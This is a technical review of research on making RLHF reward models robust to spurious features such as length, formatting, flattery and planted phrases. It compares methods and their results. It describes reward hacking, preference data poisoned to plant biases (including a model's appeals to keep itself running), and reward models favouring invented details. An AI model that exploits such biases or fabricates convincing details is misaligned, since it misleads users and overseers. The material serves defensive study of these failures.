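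The gains varied widely across transformations. Three transformations that put known jailbreak instructions (text meant to get around a model's safety training) before a harmful request account for 5.6 of the 9.1 points. The median gain was also 5.6 points. Crome's accuracy was 31.1 points below RRM's on a transformation that appends the wrong program to the correct one and vice versa. This change should not affect the ranking, because the first program returns its result before the appended code can run. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, Crome beat RRM by 19.8 points on the same transformation. In the Bradley–Terry setting, its largest loss, 18.9 points, came from adding the comment "# bad" to code. A reward model trained this way can still have large weaknesses that are hard to predict from the base model or the average score.

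### Results when a policy uses the scores

Srivastava and colleagues also used each pairwise reward model to train a policy with three rounds of direct preference optimization. They included ODIN, the earlier method that separates length from quality.

| Reward model | Length-adjusted win rate | Unadjusted win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.4% | 77.7% | 3,572 |
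| ODIN | 41.5% | 38.5% | 1,866 |
| RRM | 56.2% | 79.6% | 3,774 |
| Crome | 59.9% | 78.5% | 3,445 |

Crome had the best length-adjusted win rate, but its policy's responses were only 4% shorter than those of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. That is a small change given how much better Crome's reward model did when the correct answer was short. RRM made responses 6% longer in this experiment but 29% shorter in Liu and colleagues' own. The two experiments used different preference data and training procedures, so a method's effect on length in one setting is a poor guide to its effect in another.

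Responses chosen by best-of-N selection became less safe as the number of candidates grew, though the decline was smaller with Crome than with the ordinary reward model. Going from 2 to 32 candidates increased the share of harmful requests for which the selected response was harmful from about 33% to 42% with the ordinary model and from 32% to 39% with Crome.

### Who certifies the criteria

Crome needs no list of spurious features, but it does rely on a language model to list the relevant ones correctly. To test how much this list matters, Srivastava and colleagues replaced it with five attributes they considered spurious: emojis, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. Their chart appears to show that this lowered Crome's average RewardBench accuracy by 4.6 points. If so, the reward model still scored about two points higher than the ordinary one, so part of Crome's gain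 does not depend on listing the right features.

The same attribute can be spurious for one prompt and relevant for another. Formatting is on the spurious list in this test, but format is one of the five criteria for the question about global warming, with 15% of the total weight. That is reasonable because the user asked for a table. For a translation task, one language model listed fluency as a criterion, and most readers would agree. Which attributes are relevant has to be judged for each prompt, and in Crome no person reviews those judgments.

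The researchers compared lists of five criteria from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma-3-27B for 50 prompts. On average, the two lists shared 3.5 to 3.7 criteria, according to two other language models. Like agreement among annotators, this is weak evidence that the criteria are right, because the two models, both from Google, may have the same blind spots. When Gemma was used for all the listing and rewriting, accuracy on reWordBench was 67.9%, compared with 73.1% with Gemini and 64.7% for RRM.

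The annotators' biases can also enter through the instructions. Before rewriting, the language model lists what raises or lowers an answer on each criterion, and its input at this step shows which answer the annotators accepted. If they accepted a padded answer, the model can attribute their choice to completeness. Training on the rewritten pairs would then make the reward model favor padding as if it were completeness.

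The Crome reward model scored 87.9% on RewardBench, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, the language model used to train it, scored 85.0% when asked to judge the answers directly. So the method does more than copy Gemini's judgments. However, the comparison cannot reveal errors that affect both the criteria and the benchmark's labels.

### What rewriting changes unasked

An edit meant to change one criterion often changes others. For the question about global warming, the language model produced five improved versions of the rejected answer, one for each criterion. The versions for accuracy, completeness and clarity all added the same point, that greenhouse gases trap heat, and were longer than the original. To make the chosen answer less complete, the model deleted both descriptions and left a table with empty cells. To make it less concise, the model added an explanation that contradicted the sentence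 before it. A checking step is supposed to discard any edit that changes more than one criterion, but it discarded only one of the ten rewritten answers, the one meant to be more concise.

Following the criteria can make an answer worse. For example, the model's list of things that make an answer more concise includes the "omission of essential details or context". An edit that left out essential details would lower the answer's quality but still be labeled as an improvement in the training data.

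Srivastava and colleagues checked whether rewriting affected the answers' length, sycophancy or refusal rate. Rewriting mostly changed length only slightly, and by less than lengths differed within the original preference pairs. Another language model rated the improved answers no more sycophantic than the originals. For dangerous requests, 21.3% of improved answers were refusals, compared with 17.2% of the answers annotators had originally chosen. This difference could easily be chance, since the standard deviations across samples were 13.3 and 9.5 points, though the researchers regard it as evidence that the method improves safety.

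The researchers had to name length, sycophancy and refusal to make these checks. They would miss a side effect they had not thought to measure, so the ties are the only protection against it. Rewriting each answer a second time can cancel some side effects, but Crome does not do this.

### Whether a tie on an irrelevant question carries over

A reward model can satisfy every tie and still be biased on relevant questions. Suppose it gives 2 points for a correct answer and 0.5 points for bullet points, but only when the answer is on topic:

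$$r = \text{relevance} \times (2 \times \text{correct} + 0.5 \times \text{bullets})$$

When relevance is 0, both answers score 0 and the tie loss is at its minimum, but the bonus for bullet points is intact when relevance is 1. Srivastava and colleagues come close to describing this outcome when they write that the ties train the reward model to reward bullet points "only if the content of the answer is relevant". The training loss alone does not rule it out. The method works only if dropping the bonus altogether is easier for the network to learn than making it conditional on relevance, and the loss already pushes the network to make its rewards for accuracy and clarity conditional on relevance.

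Other kinds of ties in the experiments keep the original question. One pairs an answer with a paraphrase of itself. Another, called causally aligned, rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen one on every criterion while keeping its style. The table compares the versions with RRM, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Ties added to the rewritten pairs | RewardBench | Chat-Hard only | reWordBench |
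|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Irrelevant question | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| Causally aligned | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| Irrelevant question and causally aligned | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

Ties on irrelevant questions helped most on RewardBench, almost entirely because they prevented the large loss on Chat-Hard. This suggests that some of what the model learns from these ties carries over to relevant questions. But on reWordBench, which directly tests indifference to irrelevant changes, they did no better than training without ties. Causally aligned ties did best there, although they depend on imperfect rewriting. The ties also made almost no difference in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Leaving them out changed the policy's average response length from 1,723 to 1,722 characters and its length-adjusted win rate from 52.5% to 51.7%.

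These results suggest that a developer who wants a reward model to ignore style on relevant questions should include ties on relevant questions. Wu and colleagues report that similar training, which encourages consistent scores across paraphrases, improved robustness and the outputs of policies. They add that they cannot strictly guarantee that their machine-made paraphrases keep the original meaning. Ties on irrelevant questions avoid this problem because they leave the answers unchanged.

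### Recovering the prompt from the answer

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, measure directly how well an answer reflects its prompt. They train a decoder, here a simple linear model, to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer alone. If the answer addresses what the user asked, the prediction should be close. The error is

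$$s(x,y) = \lVert \mathbf L\,\mathbf u(y) + \mathbf b - \mathbf e(x) \rVert^2$$

where $\mathbf e(x)$ represents the prompt, $\mathbf u(y)$ represents the answer as a set of sparse-autoencoder features, and training fits $\mathbf L$ and $\mathbf b$. A lower error means a closer match.

The decoder learns from 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them written by different language models. The four answers serve the same purpose but differ in their quirks, so the quirks should average out. Lu and colleagues prove that this holds approximately when quirks are independent of the prompt's intent and add to its effect on the answer. Real quirks often violate this condition. For example, answers to requests for instructions tend to use numbered lists, so a list helps the decoder predict what the user wanted.

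The error then enters the training loss of the reward model:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) + k\,[s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r)]\big)$$

Suppose ordinary training would give the chosen answer a lead of 2 points. If the chosen answer's weighted error $k\,s$ is 1 lower than the rejected answer's, the reward model must learn a lead of 3 to reach the same loss. If it is 1 higher, a lead of 1 is enough. The reward model thus learns more from labels that agree with relevance and less from labels that conflict with it.

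The decoder ranked an original answer above a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. This fell to 79.3% with only one answer per prompt, and quadrupling the number of prompts instead of the answers raised it only to 83.3%. The decoder ranked the answers that annotators had chosen above those they had rejected in 48.7% of cases, which is no better than guessing. Lu and colleagues see this as a strength because the error adds information that the labels lack, but it also means that the error cannot identify the better of two ordinary answers.

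With Gemma-2-9B, the method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for RRM. With Gemma-2-2B, RRM scored higher, 75.5% to 74.5%. On 100 conversational prompts, an ordinary reward model split about 25 to 75 between long and short versions of the same answer, while the new one split 48 to 52. The new model also chose an on-topic answer over a slightly off-topic one 64% of the time, up from 50%. The effect on best-of-8 selection was small. The selected answers were 3% shorter and their length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, but the unadjusted rate stayed at 41.0%.

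Rewarding relevance conflicts with safety, because a refusal deliberately does not do what the prompt asks. Lu and colleagues turn off the extra term for the roughly 7% of training pairs where the chosen answer matches the prompt much less well than the rejected one. Accuracy on safety prompts still fell slightly, from 89.7% to 88.2%. RRM lowered it to 81.0% in the same comparison, as expected if borrowed refusals are often mislabeled. Lu and colleagues also warn that a false answer can match its prompt as well as a true one. An answer that only restates the question might match it even better.

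## Separating quality from other information inside the reward model

Besides adding altered examples to the training data, developers can change the reward model itself so that only some of its internal information about a response affects the score. A language model's activations reflect a response's length, tone, topic and correctness, among other things, and an ordinary reward model can use all of this information. If training could keep only the information that determines quality, nobody would have to name the spurious features. But developers usually have only the preference labels to separate that information from the rest.

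### Limiting how much information reaches the score

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, use an information bottleneck, which compresses the representation of a response before the reward model scores it. Let $X$ be the prompt and response, $Y$ the preference label, and $Z$ the compressed representation. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how many bits one variable reveals about another. The objective is

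$$\max\; I(Z;Y) - \gamma\, I(X;Z \mid Y).$$

The first term rewards information that predicts the label. The second penalizes any further information about the text, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty.

Since these quantities are too hard to compute exactly, InfoRM optimizes an approximation. For each response, the network outputs a list of means $\mu$ and variances $\sigma^2$, draws a random number from each of the corresponding normal distributions, and computes the score from these numbers. Training adds a penalty for each number to the usual preference loss:

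$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big)$$

The penalty is zero if the mean is 0 and the variance is 1 for every response, but the number is then pure noise. If the network records length by setting the mean to 1 for long responses and −1 for short ones, with a variance of 0.25, the penalty is 0.82. Length therefore stays in the representation only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

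Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM in a simulation in which a larger reward model replaced human judges so they could track the true reward. With an ordinary reward model, the true reward eventually fell while the learned score kept rising. With InfoRM, both kept rising, even when the researchers deliberately mislabeled 25% of the training pairs. They then trained on real human preferences and had GPT-4 compare policies on helpfulness prompts. The InfoRM policy won 49.0% and lost 19.5% of its comparisons with a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty.

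Compression handles random labeling errors well because no simple property of the responses predicts them, but a spurious feature does predict the labels. Suppose 85% of chosen responses and 15% of rejected ones are long, while 75% of chosen responses and 25% of rejected ones are correct. If the representation has room for only one of these features, length provides 0.39 bits about the label and correctness provides 0.19. The objective also penalizes extra information, which is 0.61 bits for length and 0.81 for correctness. Length is better on both terms, so the objective favors it for every value of $\gamma$.

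Compression can also remove information that matters. When Yang and colleagues trained InfoRM on mathematics with its recommended settings, its accuracy on familiar kinds of problems was 66.1%, close to the 67.9% of an ordinary reward model. But the policy trained with InfoRM solved only 48.0% of these problems, while the policy trained with the ordinary reward model solved 67.8%. Many of the InfoRM policy's solutions stopped before giving a final answer in the required format. InfoRM's scoring was partly responsible, because it lowered the score only 29% of the time when the researchers changed the final answer in a correct solution to a wrong one.

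The compressed representation may still help developers notice reward hacking that they did not anticipate. Miao and colleagues (2024) found that overoptimized responses tend to lie far from the reference policy's responses in this representation. They group the policy's responses into clusters, measure the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest reference response, and sum the distances, weighted by cluster size, to get an index. In one training run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when the outliers appeared. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports the same separation with a different distance measure. In both papers, GPT-4 labeled responses as hacked or not. Its instructions in the 2024 paper described known failures such as repetition and excessive caution, so the results do not show that the index detects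 subtler biases.

### Penalizing information about a named attribute

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, point out that InfoRM cannot guarantee the removal of a bias because nothing in its objective refers to the biased attribute. Their method, DIR, adds this reference. With $P$ for the reward model's predicted preference between responses $y$ and $\bar y$, and $b$ for an attribute such as which response is longer, the objective is

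$$\max\; I(P; x, y, \bar y) - \lambda\, I(P; b).$$

To estimate the second term, a small classifier tries to predict $b$ from the difference between the two responses' activations. The penalty is the classifier's average log-probability for each pair's own attribute minus its average for attributes taken from the whole batch. It is near zero when the activations reveal nothing about $b$. The classifier and the reward model take turns updating. (The published loss has the wrong sign on this penalty and would reward the model for revealing $b$ if taken literally.)

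DIR reduced a planted preference for bold text from 89.0% of pairs to 51.2%, and a planted preference for lists from 92.5% to 52.0%. The correlation between length and score fell only from 0.53 to 0.47. Li and colleagues also planted the phrase "Yes, you are right" in 80% of their training pairs, and in 70% of those pairs it was in the chosen response. On test pairs with the phrase added to the worse response, accuracy was 79.7% for an ordinary reward model, 84.0% for InfoRM and 86.2% for DIR. Like the MMD penalty, DIR needs a label for the attribute on every training pair. InfoRM achieved about two thirds of DIR's gain in this test without any information about the phrase.

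### CausalRM: two compartments and an adversary

Yang and colleagues extend InfoRM without naming an attribute. Their model, CausalRM, keeps the information that InfoRM would discard but stores it where the score cannot use it. It has five parts:

1. **Backbone.** A language model turns the prompt and response into a vector $h$.
2. **Split.** Linear layers turn $h$ into two sets of noisy numbers, 128 in a "causal" part $z^c$ and 512 in a "non-causal" part $z^{nc}$.
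3. **Reward head.** A linear layer computes the score from $z^c$ alone.
4. **Decoder.** Another linear layer tries to reconstruct $h$ from both parts together.
5. **Adversary.** A last linear layer tries to predict the preferred response from $z^{nc}$ alone.

The backbone, the split, the reward head and the decoder minimize

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 L^{c}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_2 L^{nc}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda_4 L_{\text{adv}}.$$

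$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual preference loss, computed from $z^c$. The two KL terms are InfoRM's compression penalty, applied to each part. $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the squared error in reconstructing $h$, which prevents the model from simply discarding information. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's preference loss. In the experiments, the adversarial term has a weight of 0.05, and the KL and reconstruction terms have weights of 0.001 each.

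The adversarial term is meant to keep information about quality out of $z^{nc}$. The adversary is trained to minimize $L_{\text{adv}}$, while the minus sign trains the rest of the network to increase it. In practice, a gradient reversal layer between $z^{nc}$ and the adversary leaves values unchanged in the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient in the backward pass. If $z^{nc}$ contains information about whether a response is correct, the adversary learns to predict the label from it, and the reversed gradient then changes the split so that $z^{nc}$ contains less of that information. Because the adversary is linear, it can miss information that only a nonlinear function could extract.

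This mechanism protects any feature that predicts the label, including spurious ones. If annotators favor long responses, an adversary with access to length can predict their choices, so the reversed gradient removes length from $z^{nc}$. The decoder still needs length to reconstruct $h$, which pushes length into $z^c$, where the reward head can use it. Only the compression penalty on $z^c$ discourages this, and it applies equally to correctness. The loss therefore does not, in general, distinguish quality from a spurious feature that predicts the label.

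The experimental results are nevertheless good. The table also includes GoalRM, an earlier method that improves the reward model's representation by contrasting preferred and rejected responses but does not split it.

| Measure | Ordinary | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy, unfamiliar mathematics | 83.0% | 82.2% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Reward model's accuracy, unfamiliar dialogue | 59.7% | 60.7% | 59.8% | 62.3% |
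| Policy's accuracy, familiar mathematics | 67.8% | 72.5% | 48.0% | 74.0% |
| Policy's accuracy, unfamiliar mathematics | 83.1% | 88.5% | 49.9% | 89.6% |
| Score falls when a right final answer becomes wrong | 65.0% | 70.1% | 29.1% | 86.1% |

CausalRM responds to the final answer much more reliably than the others, but its policy is only 1.1 to 1.5 points better than GoalRM's. Most of the improvement over ordinary training therefore doesn't require separating the two kinds of information.

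Yang and colleagues also added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training responses, then to a random 30% of both chosen and rejected test responses. Compared with the same methods trained on clean data, accuracy on familiar dialogue fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. In mathematics, CausalRM's average score barely changed with solution length. Its standard deviation across groups of solutions sorted by length was 0.03, compared with 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for the MMD penalty, even though both target length explicitly. Without the adversary, CausalRM's standard deviation rose to 0.13.

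It is unclear why the adversary helped with length. Perhaps length predicted the labels poorly in the mathematics data, in which case the adversary would not have kept it out of $z^{nc}$. The measurement also covers only chosen solutions to different problems, so it cannot show how lengthening a particular solution would affect the score.

Removing any part of the design lowered accuracy. On familiar mathematics, accuracy fell by 1.6 points without the decoder, 3.1 without the adversary and 9.7 without either compression penalty. The parts are therefore useful, but these comparisons don't show that $z^c$ contains only causes of quality.

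### What a split can recover in principle

Unlabelled text cannot determine such a split. Suppose quality $q$ and length $l$ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. Define two mixtures,

$$u = \frac{q+l}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{q-l}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The variables $u$ and $v$ are also independent and standard normal. A model that generates text from $u$ and $v$ can first convert them back to $q$ and $l$, so it can produce exactly the same texts with the same frequencies. We therefore can't tell which pair is the real one, however much text we have. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this result for unsupervised disentanglement, the attempt to recover separate underlying factors from unlabelled data. Without assumptions about the data or the model, a representation that mixes the factors completely can fit the data just as well as one that separates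 them.

Preference labels reflect both quality and any bonus that annotators give to length, so recovering quality alone requires a further assumption.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, state such assumptions explicitly. They suppose that hidden variables generate each prompt and response $T$:

$$T = g(Z_C, Z_S)$$

The function $g$ is invertible, so the text determines the hidden variables. An observed variable $S$, such as length, represents the spurious attribute. $Z_S$ contains the hidden variables that depend on $S$, and $Z_C$ contains those that are independent of it. The researchers aim to recover $Z_C$ up to an invertible transformation, so that the learned variables contain exactly the same information as $Z_C$, possibly in another form.

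The paper's first theorem covers the case where $S$ is known. It assumes that any set of hidden values that cannot be described using $Z_C$ alone has different probabilities for at least two values of $S$. The proof is by contradiction. The learned representation must have the same distribution for every value of $S$. If it depended on $Z_S$, some set of its values would have different probabilities for, say, long and short responses, which would violate this requirement. The representation can therefore depend only on $Z_C$.

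The assumption fails in the earlier example of stories and calculations, where half the responses of each kind are long. The property "long story or short calculation" depends on length, yet it is equally common among long and short responses. A model could therefore store this property in its supposedly bias-free part and still fit the data perfectly. The method would also remove accuracy in the earlier example of two writers, because accuracy is correlated with length there and so falls outside the definition of $Z_C$.

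The second theorem needs no measurement of the spurious attribute. Instead, it uses scores from several annotators and assumes that each annotator's reward is a linear function of some subset of the hidden variables:

$$R_k = W^{(k)} Z_{A_k} + \varepsilon_k$$

Here $A_k$ lists the variables that matter to annotator $k$, $W^{(k)}$ gives their weights, and $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise. Suppose one annotator cares about correctness, clarity and length, and another about correctness, clarity and headings. The theorem lets a developer recover the shared variables, correctness and clarity, without knowing what the other variables are.

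This requires the hidden variables and the annotators' weights to vary enough. With 128 hidden variables, there must be at least 128 annotators with linearly independent sets of weights. The shared variables are the bias-free ones only if every annotator cares about every aspect of quality and no spurious feature appeals to all of them. Otherwise, the method could drop clarity because one annotator ignores it, or keep length because all of them like it. The result formalizes the idea that disagreement between annotators can expose spurious features. Training across environments has the same limitation, since it can't expose a spurious feature that predicts the reward equally well in every environment.

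Yang and colleagues prove a similar theorem for CausalRM under almost the same variability condition as Ng and colleagues' first theorem. They also assume that the learned $z^c$ has the same distribution in several environments. However, CausalRM's training loss does not use environments, so it does not enforce this assumption. The theorem describes what a successful split would achieve but does not guarantee that training will find one.

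Ng and colleagues tested only the case where the spurious attribute is known. Their method, CARD, trains an encoder to encode text as the two sets of variables and a decoder to rebuild the text from them. A further penalty discourages dependence between the learned $Z_C$ and the attribute. They then train a reward model on the learned $Z_C$ alone. On synthetic data with known hidden variables, the learned and true versions of $Z_C$ predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect recovery.

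The experiments also used two text datasets with planted biases and varied how often each bias pointed to the right answer. In the first dataset, "Yes, you are right" usually signaled a correct answer during training. In the second, positive shoe reviews mentioned color and negative ones mentioned size. The table shows each reward model's lowest accuracy across these frequencies.

| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Shoe reviews |
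|---|---|---|
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| MMD penalty | 54% | 34% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD did best on both, although 60% is not far above chance. Much of its gain on the shoe reviews may come from the encoder rather than the separation, since a reward model trained on all of the encoder's variables, including the spurious ones, reached 55%. The separation made a larger difference to the measured bias, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

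### Averaging several reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and rely on what they have in common, instead of splitting one representation. An ensemble combines the models' scores. Miao and colleagues tested a version that averages the scores and also accounts for how much the models disagree. WARM (weight averaged reward models) averages the weights of reward models that start from the same network but train with different settings. This produces a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals.

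Both methods reduce errors that differ between members. Suppose the score from member $i$ is

$$r_i = r^* + b + e_i,$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ is a bonus for a spurious feature that every member has learned, and $e_i$ is the member's own error. If the individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, averaging six members reduces it to 0.41. But the average of six identical bonuses is still $b$. A penalty for disagreement does not help either, because the members agree about the bonus. Members trained on the same preference data are likely to share many such bonuses, and a shared bonus stands out more once averaging has removed the noise around it. Eisenstein and colleagues put the general conclusion in the title of their 2023 paper on ensembles, which "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

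In Miao and colleagues' comparisons on helpfulness prompts, the InfoRM policy beat the ensemble's policy by 43.1% to 23.8% and WARM's by 41.1% to 25.5%. Combining InfoRM with either method worked better than using that method alone. These comparisons measure overall quality, so they do not show which biases remained.

### When quality and bias rise together

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, designed a harder test. They trained a policy to answer prompts containing "can you" in one of two ways, each about half the time. One kind was accurate and safe but kept mentioning "AI", whether or not it was relevant. The other was unhelpful or harmful and did not contain the word. They sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and paired the best answer with the worst.

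In 41.2% of these pairs, only the chosen answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. With human judges, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%. But when two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. The bias entered the data because the word was correlated with quality in the policy's answers, not simply because the judges liked the word.

Hahm and colleagues then trained four kinds of reward model on the data: an ordinary one, InfoRM, WARM and RRM, which adds responses from other prompts. To separate bias from quality, they used the models to score 1,000 new pairs of answers that were as similar as possible, except that one answer in each pair repeatedly mentioned "AI".

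| Reward model | Favored the "AI" version | Average bonus for "AI" | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | 0.61 | 1.68 |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| WARM | 96.8% | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| RRM | 62.6% | 0.27 | 1.75 |

WARM gave almost the same bonus as the ordinary reward model, but its scores varied much less, so the bonus decided more of the comparisons. This would be expected if averaging removes errors specific to individual models but keeps an error they share. InfoRM showed a milder version of the same pattern. The word "AI" predicted the labels very well and takes little information to represent, so compression would not be expected to remove it.

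RRM was the only method that reduced the bias. Its borrowed responses supplied some of the missing comparisons. In the enlarged dataset, only the chosen answer mentioned "AI" in 10.3% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 4.1%. The test shows that compressing or averaging cannot make up for comparisons missing from the data, while adding crude comparisons helps somewhat, even if nobody names the feature. Hahm and colleagues did not test CausalRM, Crome or training across environments.

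The effect on policies is harder to interpret. With reinforcement learning against the ordinary reward model, the share of responses mentioning "AI" rose from 19% to 100%. WARM's policy also reached 100% and won more than 90% of comparisons with the starting policy. The share peaked at 59% with InfoRM and 67% with RRM, but their policies won only 64% and 70% of comparisons. Hahm and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and quality. Such a trade-off is likely with their starting policy, which had learned to write good answers mainly in the style that mentions "AI". A reward model that slowed learning in general would also slow the rise in responses mentioning "AI".

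Four reward models trained elsewhere did not have the bias, favoring the "AI" version in only 13% to 30% of the matched pairs. But when the researchers used them for best-of-N selection from the tampered policy, the selected answers still mentioned "AI" more often as N grew. The better answers in the pool were mostly the ones that mentioned "AI", so even a perfect measure of quality would have selected them. No correction to the reward model can solve this part of the problem, because the policy must first produce good answers without the bias.

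To isolate the reward model's contribution, Hahm and colleagues took two ordinary policies in which "AI" was not linked to quality and trained them against reward models fitted to the tampered data. When each policy reached its highest win rate, the share of responses mentioning "AI" had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. The biased reward models spread the bias to new policies, but far less than in the main experiment.

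The planted link was unusually strong, but the effect did not depend on its full strength or on the trigger phrase. Best-of-16 selection still raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 11.0% to 33.2% when those answers were only slightly better than the others, though the share did not rise when the two kinds were about equally good. Hahm and colleagues also planted nine other biases, including promotion of Tesla and Coca-Cola, sexism, and appeals by the model to keep itself running, and best-of-N selection amplified all of them. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether ordinary training creates such links between quality and unwanted behavior.

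## Searching for unnamed biases by testing the reward model

Hahm and colleagues could measure the bias toward "AI" because they had planted it. To find a bias that nobody planted, a developer can test the trained reward model. A reward model will score any text, so a program can propose a feature, add it to some responses and check whether their scores rise. This requires no access to the training data or the model's activations. But good features raise scores too, so the developer still needs a way to tell a bias from a reasonable preference.

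### Proposing and testing candidates

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use a second model to make this distinction. They have a strong language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge the same responses, and they look for features that raise the score although the judge dislikes them. They call any feature described in ordinary words an attribute. For an attribute $A$, they collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, $y_1$ with the attribute and $y_0$ without it, and compute

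$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big], \qquad J(A) = \text{share of pairs in which the judge prefers } y_1,$$

counting a tie as half. The attribute is a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$.

They tested Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They searched separately within each of 20 prompt topics, because a preference can depend on the topic. For example, a list barely changed the reward model's score on a broad mix of prompts (+0.02) but added 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides.

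The search has five steps:

1. **Propose.** Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model compares several answers to one prompt and suggests attributes that the high-scoring ones share. Its instructions do not mention reward-model biases, so that it does not simply list known ones. The researchers also reverse the scores it sees, which leads it to look for faults in the answers that the reward model likes.
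2. **Rewrite.** A language model adds each attribute to a sample of responses, changing as little else as possible.
3. **Score.** The reward model and the judge compare the responses with and without the attribute.
4. **Select.** The program keeps the attributes with the best combinations of high $R(A)$ and low $J(A)$.
5. **Mutate.** A language model writes four variations of each surviving attribute, and the program returns to the second step.

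Finally, the program retests the remaining attributes on new prompts, using rewriting models from three companies. The researchers then remove duplicates and any attributes they themselves do not consider undesirable.

### What the search found

Seventeen candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics, reached a final test on unseen prompts. Ten were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows five of these ten and, in the last row, one that failed. The figures are averages over the three rewriting models.

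| Topic of the prompts | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on politics | Triple spaces between words | +1.16 | 2% |
| Made-up events | A quotation from an official, without a source | +1.21 | 13% |
| The model's consciousness | A claim to learn continuously | +0.79 | 12% |
| Conspiracy theories | Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | +2.82 | 21% |
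| Unethical behavior | Common mistakes that get people caught | +1.19 | 34% |
| Python debugging | The ending "Hope this helps!" | +0.92 | 50% |

"Hope this helps!" did not meet the definition because the judge was indifferent to it, and the definition requires active dislike. But the phrase raises the reward by almost a point without improving the answer, so it is a spurious feature whether or not anybody dislikes it. The definition therefore excludes harmless-looking quirks that a policy could still learn to overuse. A single mention of a goblin might be excluded for the same reason.

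Two of the ten successes have weaker support than the others. The test required each condition to hold for at least two of the three rewriting models, but the two could differ between conditions. For the list of mistakes that get people caught, only GPT-5 mini's rewrites clearly met both conditions. The reward model did not clearly favor Grok's rewrites, and the judge did not disfavor Claude Haiku's. The same is true of an attribute that encourages conspiracy theorists to gather evidence.

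The triple spaces surprised the researchers most. They traced the attribute back through the rounds of the search:

| Round | Attribute | $R(A)$ | $J(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 0.03 |

This line of attributes began because one of the sampled responses happened to contain a typing error. The first two attributes lowered the reward model's score, so a search that kept only attributes that raised the score would have stopped there.

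Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy then measured the effect of triple spaces on all 20 topics. The effect ranged from +2.37 on conspiracy theories to −3.68 on workplace emails, and was clearly positive on 11 topics and clearly negative on 7. The average over the 20 topics was only +0.07, so a search that pooled all the prompts would probably have missed the bias.

The unsourced quotation led to a broader finding. When a user asked whether a newspaper had corrected a poll, the original response declined to answer, and the rewritten one added a denial from a made-up editor. The search had found only this special case, but the researchers suspected a general preference for invented details. To test it, they wrote a new attribute for responses that give specific, subtly false information about the fictitious event. Adding such information raised the reward by 2.52 points, though the judge preferred it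 in only 16% of pairs. The researchers suggest that this preference may help explain why language models become more convincing during RLHF.

### How much the search misses

To check whether the repeated rounds help, the researchers compared three searches that each tested 320 attributes per topic. One ran five rounds with four variations of each surviving attribute, another ran three rounds with eight variations, and a flat search generated all its candidates at once. They measured the total strength of the biases found, counting a bias less if it resembled a stronger one. The five-round search did best and the flat search worst. However, they ran each search only once, and only six topics produced any biases.

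They also tested whether the proposal step could detect a planted bias. They used the same reward model in both roles, but added a bonus for an attribute in one role and subtracted it in the other. They also added random noise to the rewards. The attributes were an affirmative opening such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. The language model often proposed the right attribute even when the bonus was small compared with the noise. It did much worse when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled responses had the attribute.

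The proposal step therefore depends on what the sampled models already write. Mutation can propose other features, as it did with triple spaces, but it may not find the ones a policy discovers during optimization. Conversely, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy warn that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found. None of the sampled responses checked for triple spaces contained them, and a policy that never tries an attribute cannot learn that it raises the reward. The study covers only one reward model and does not report any attempt to retrain it.

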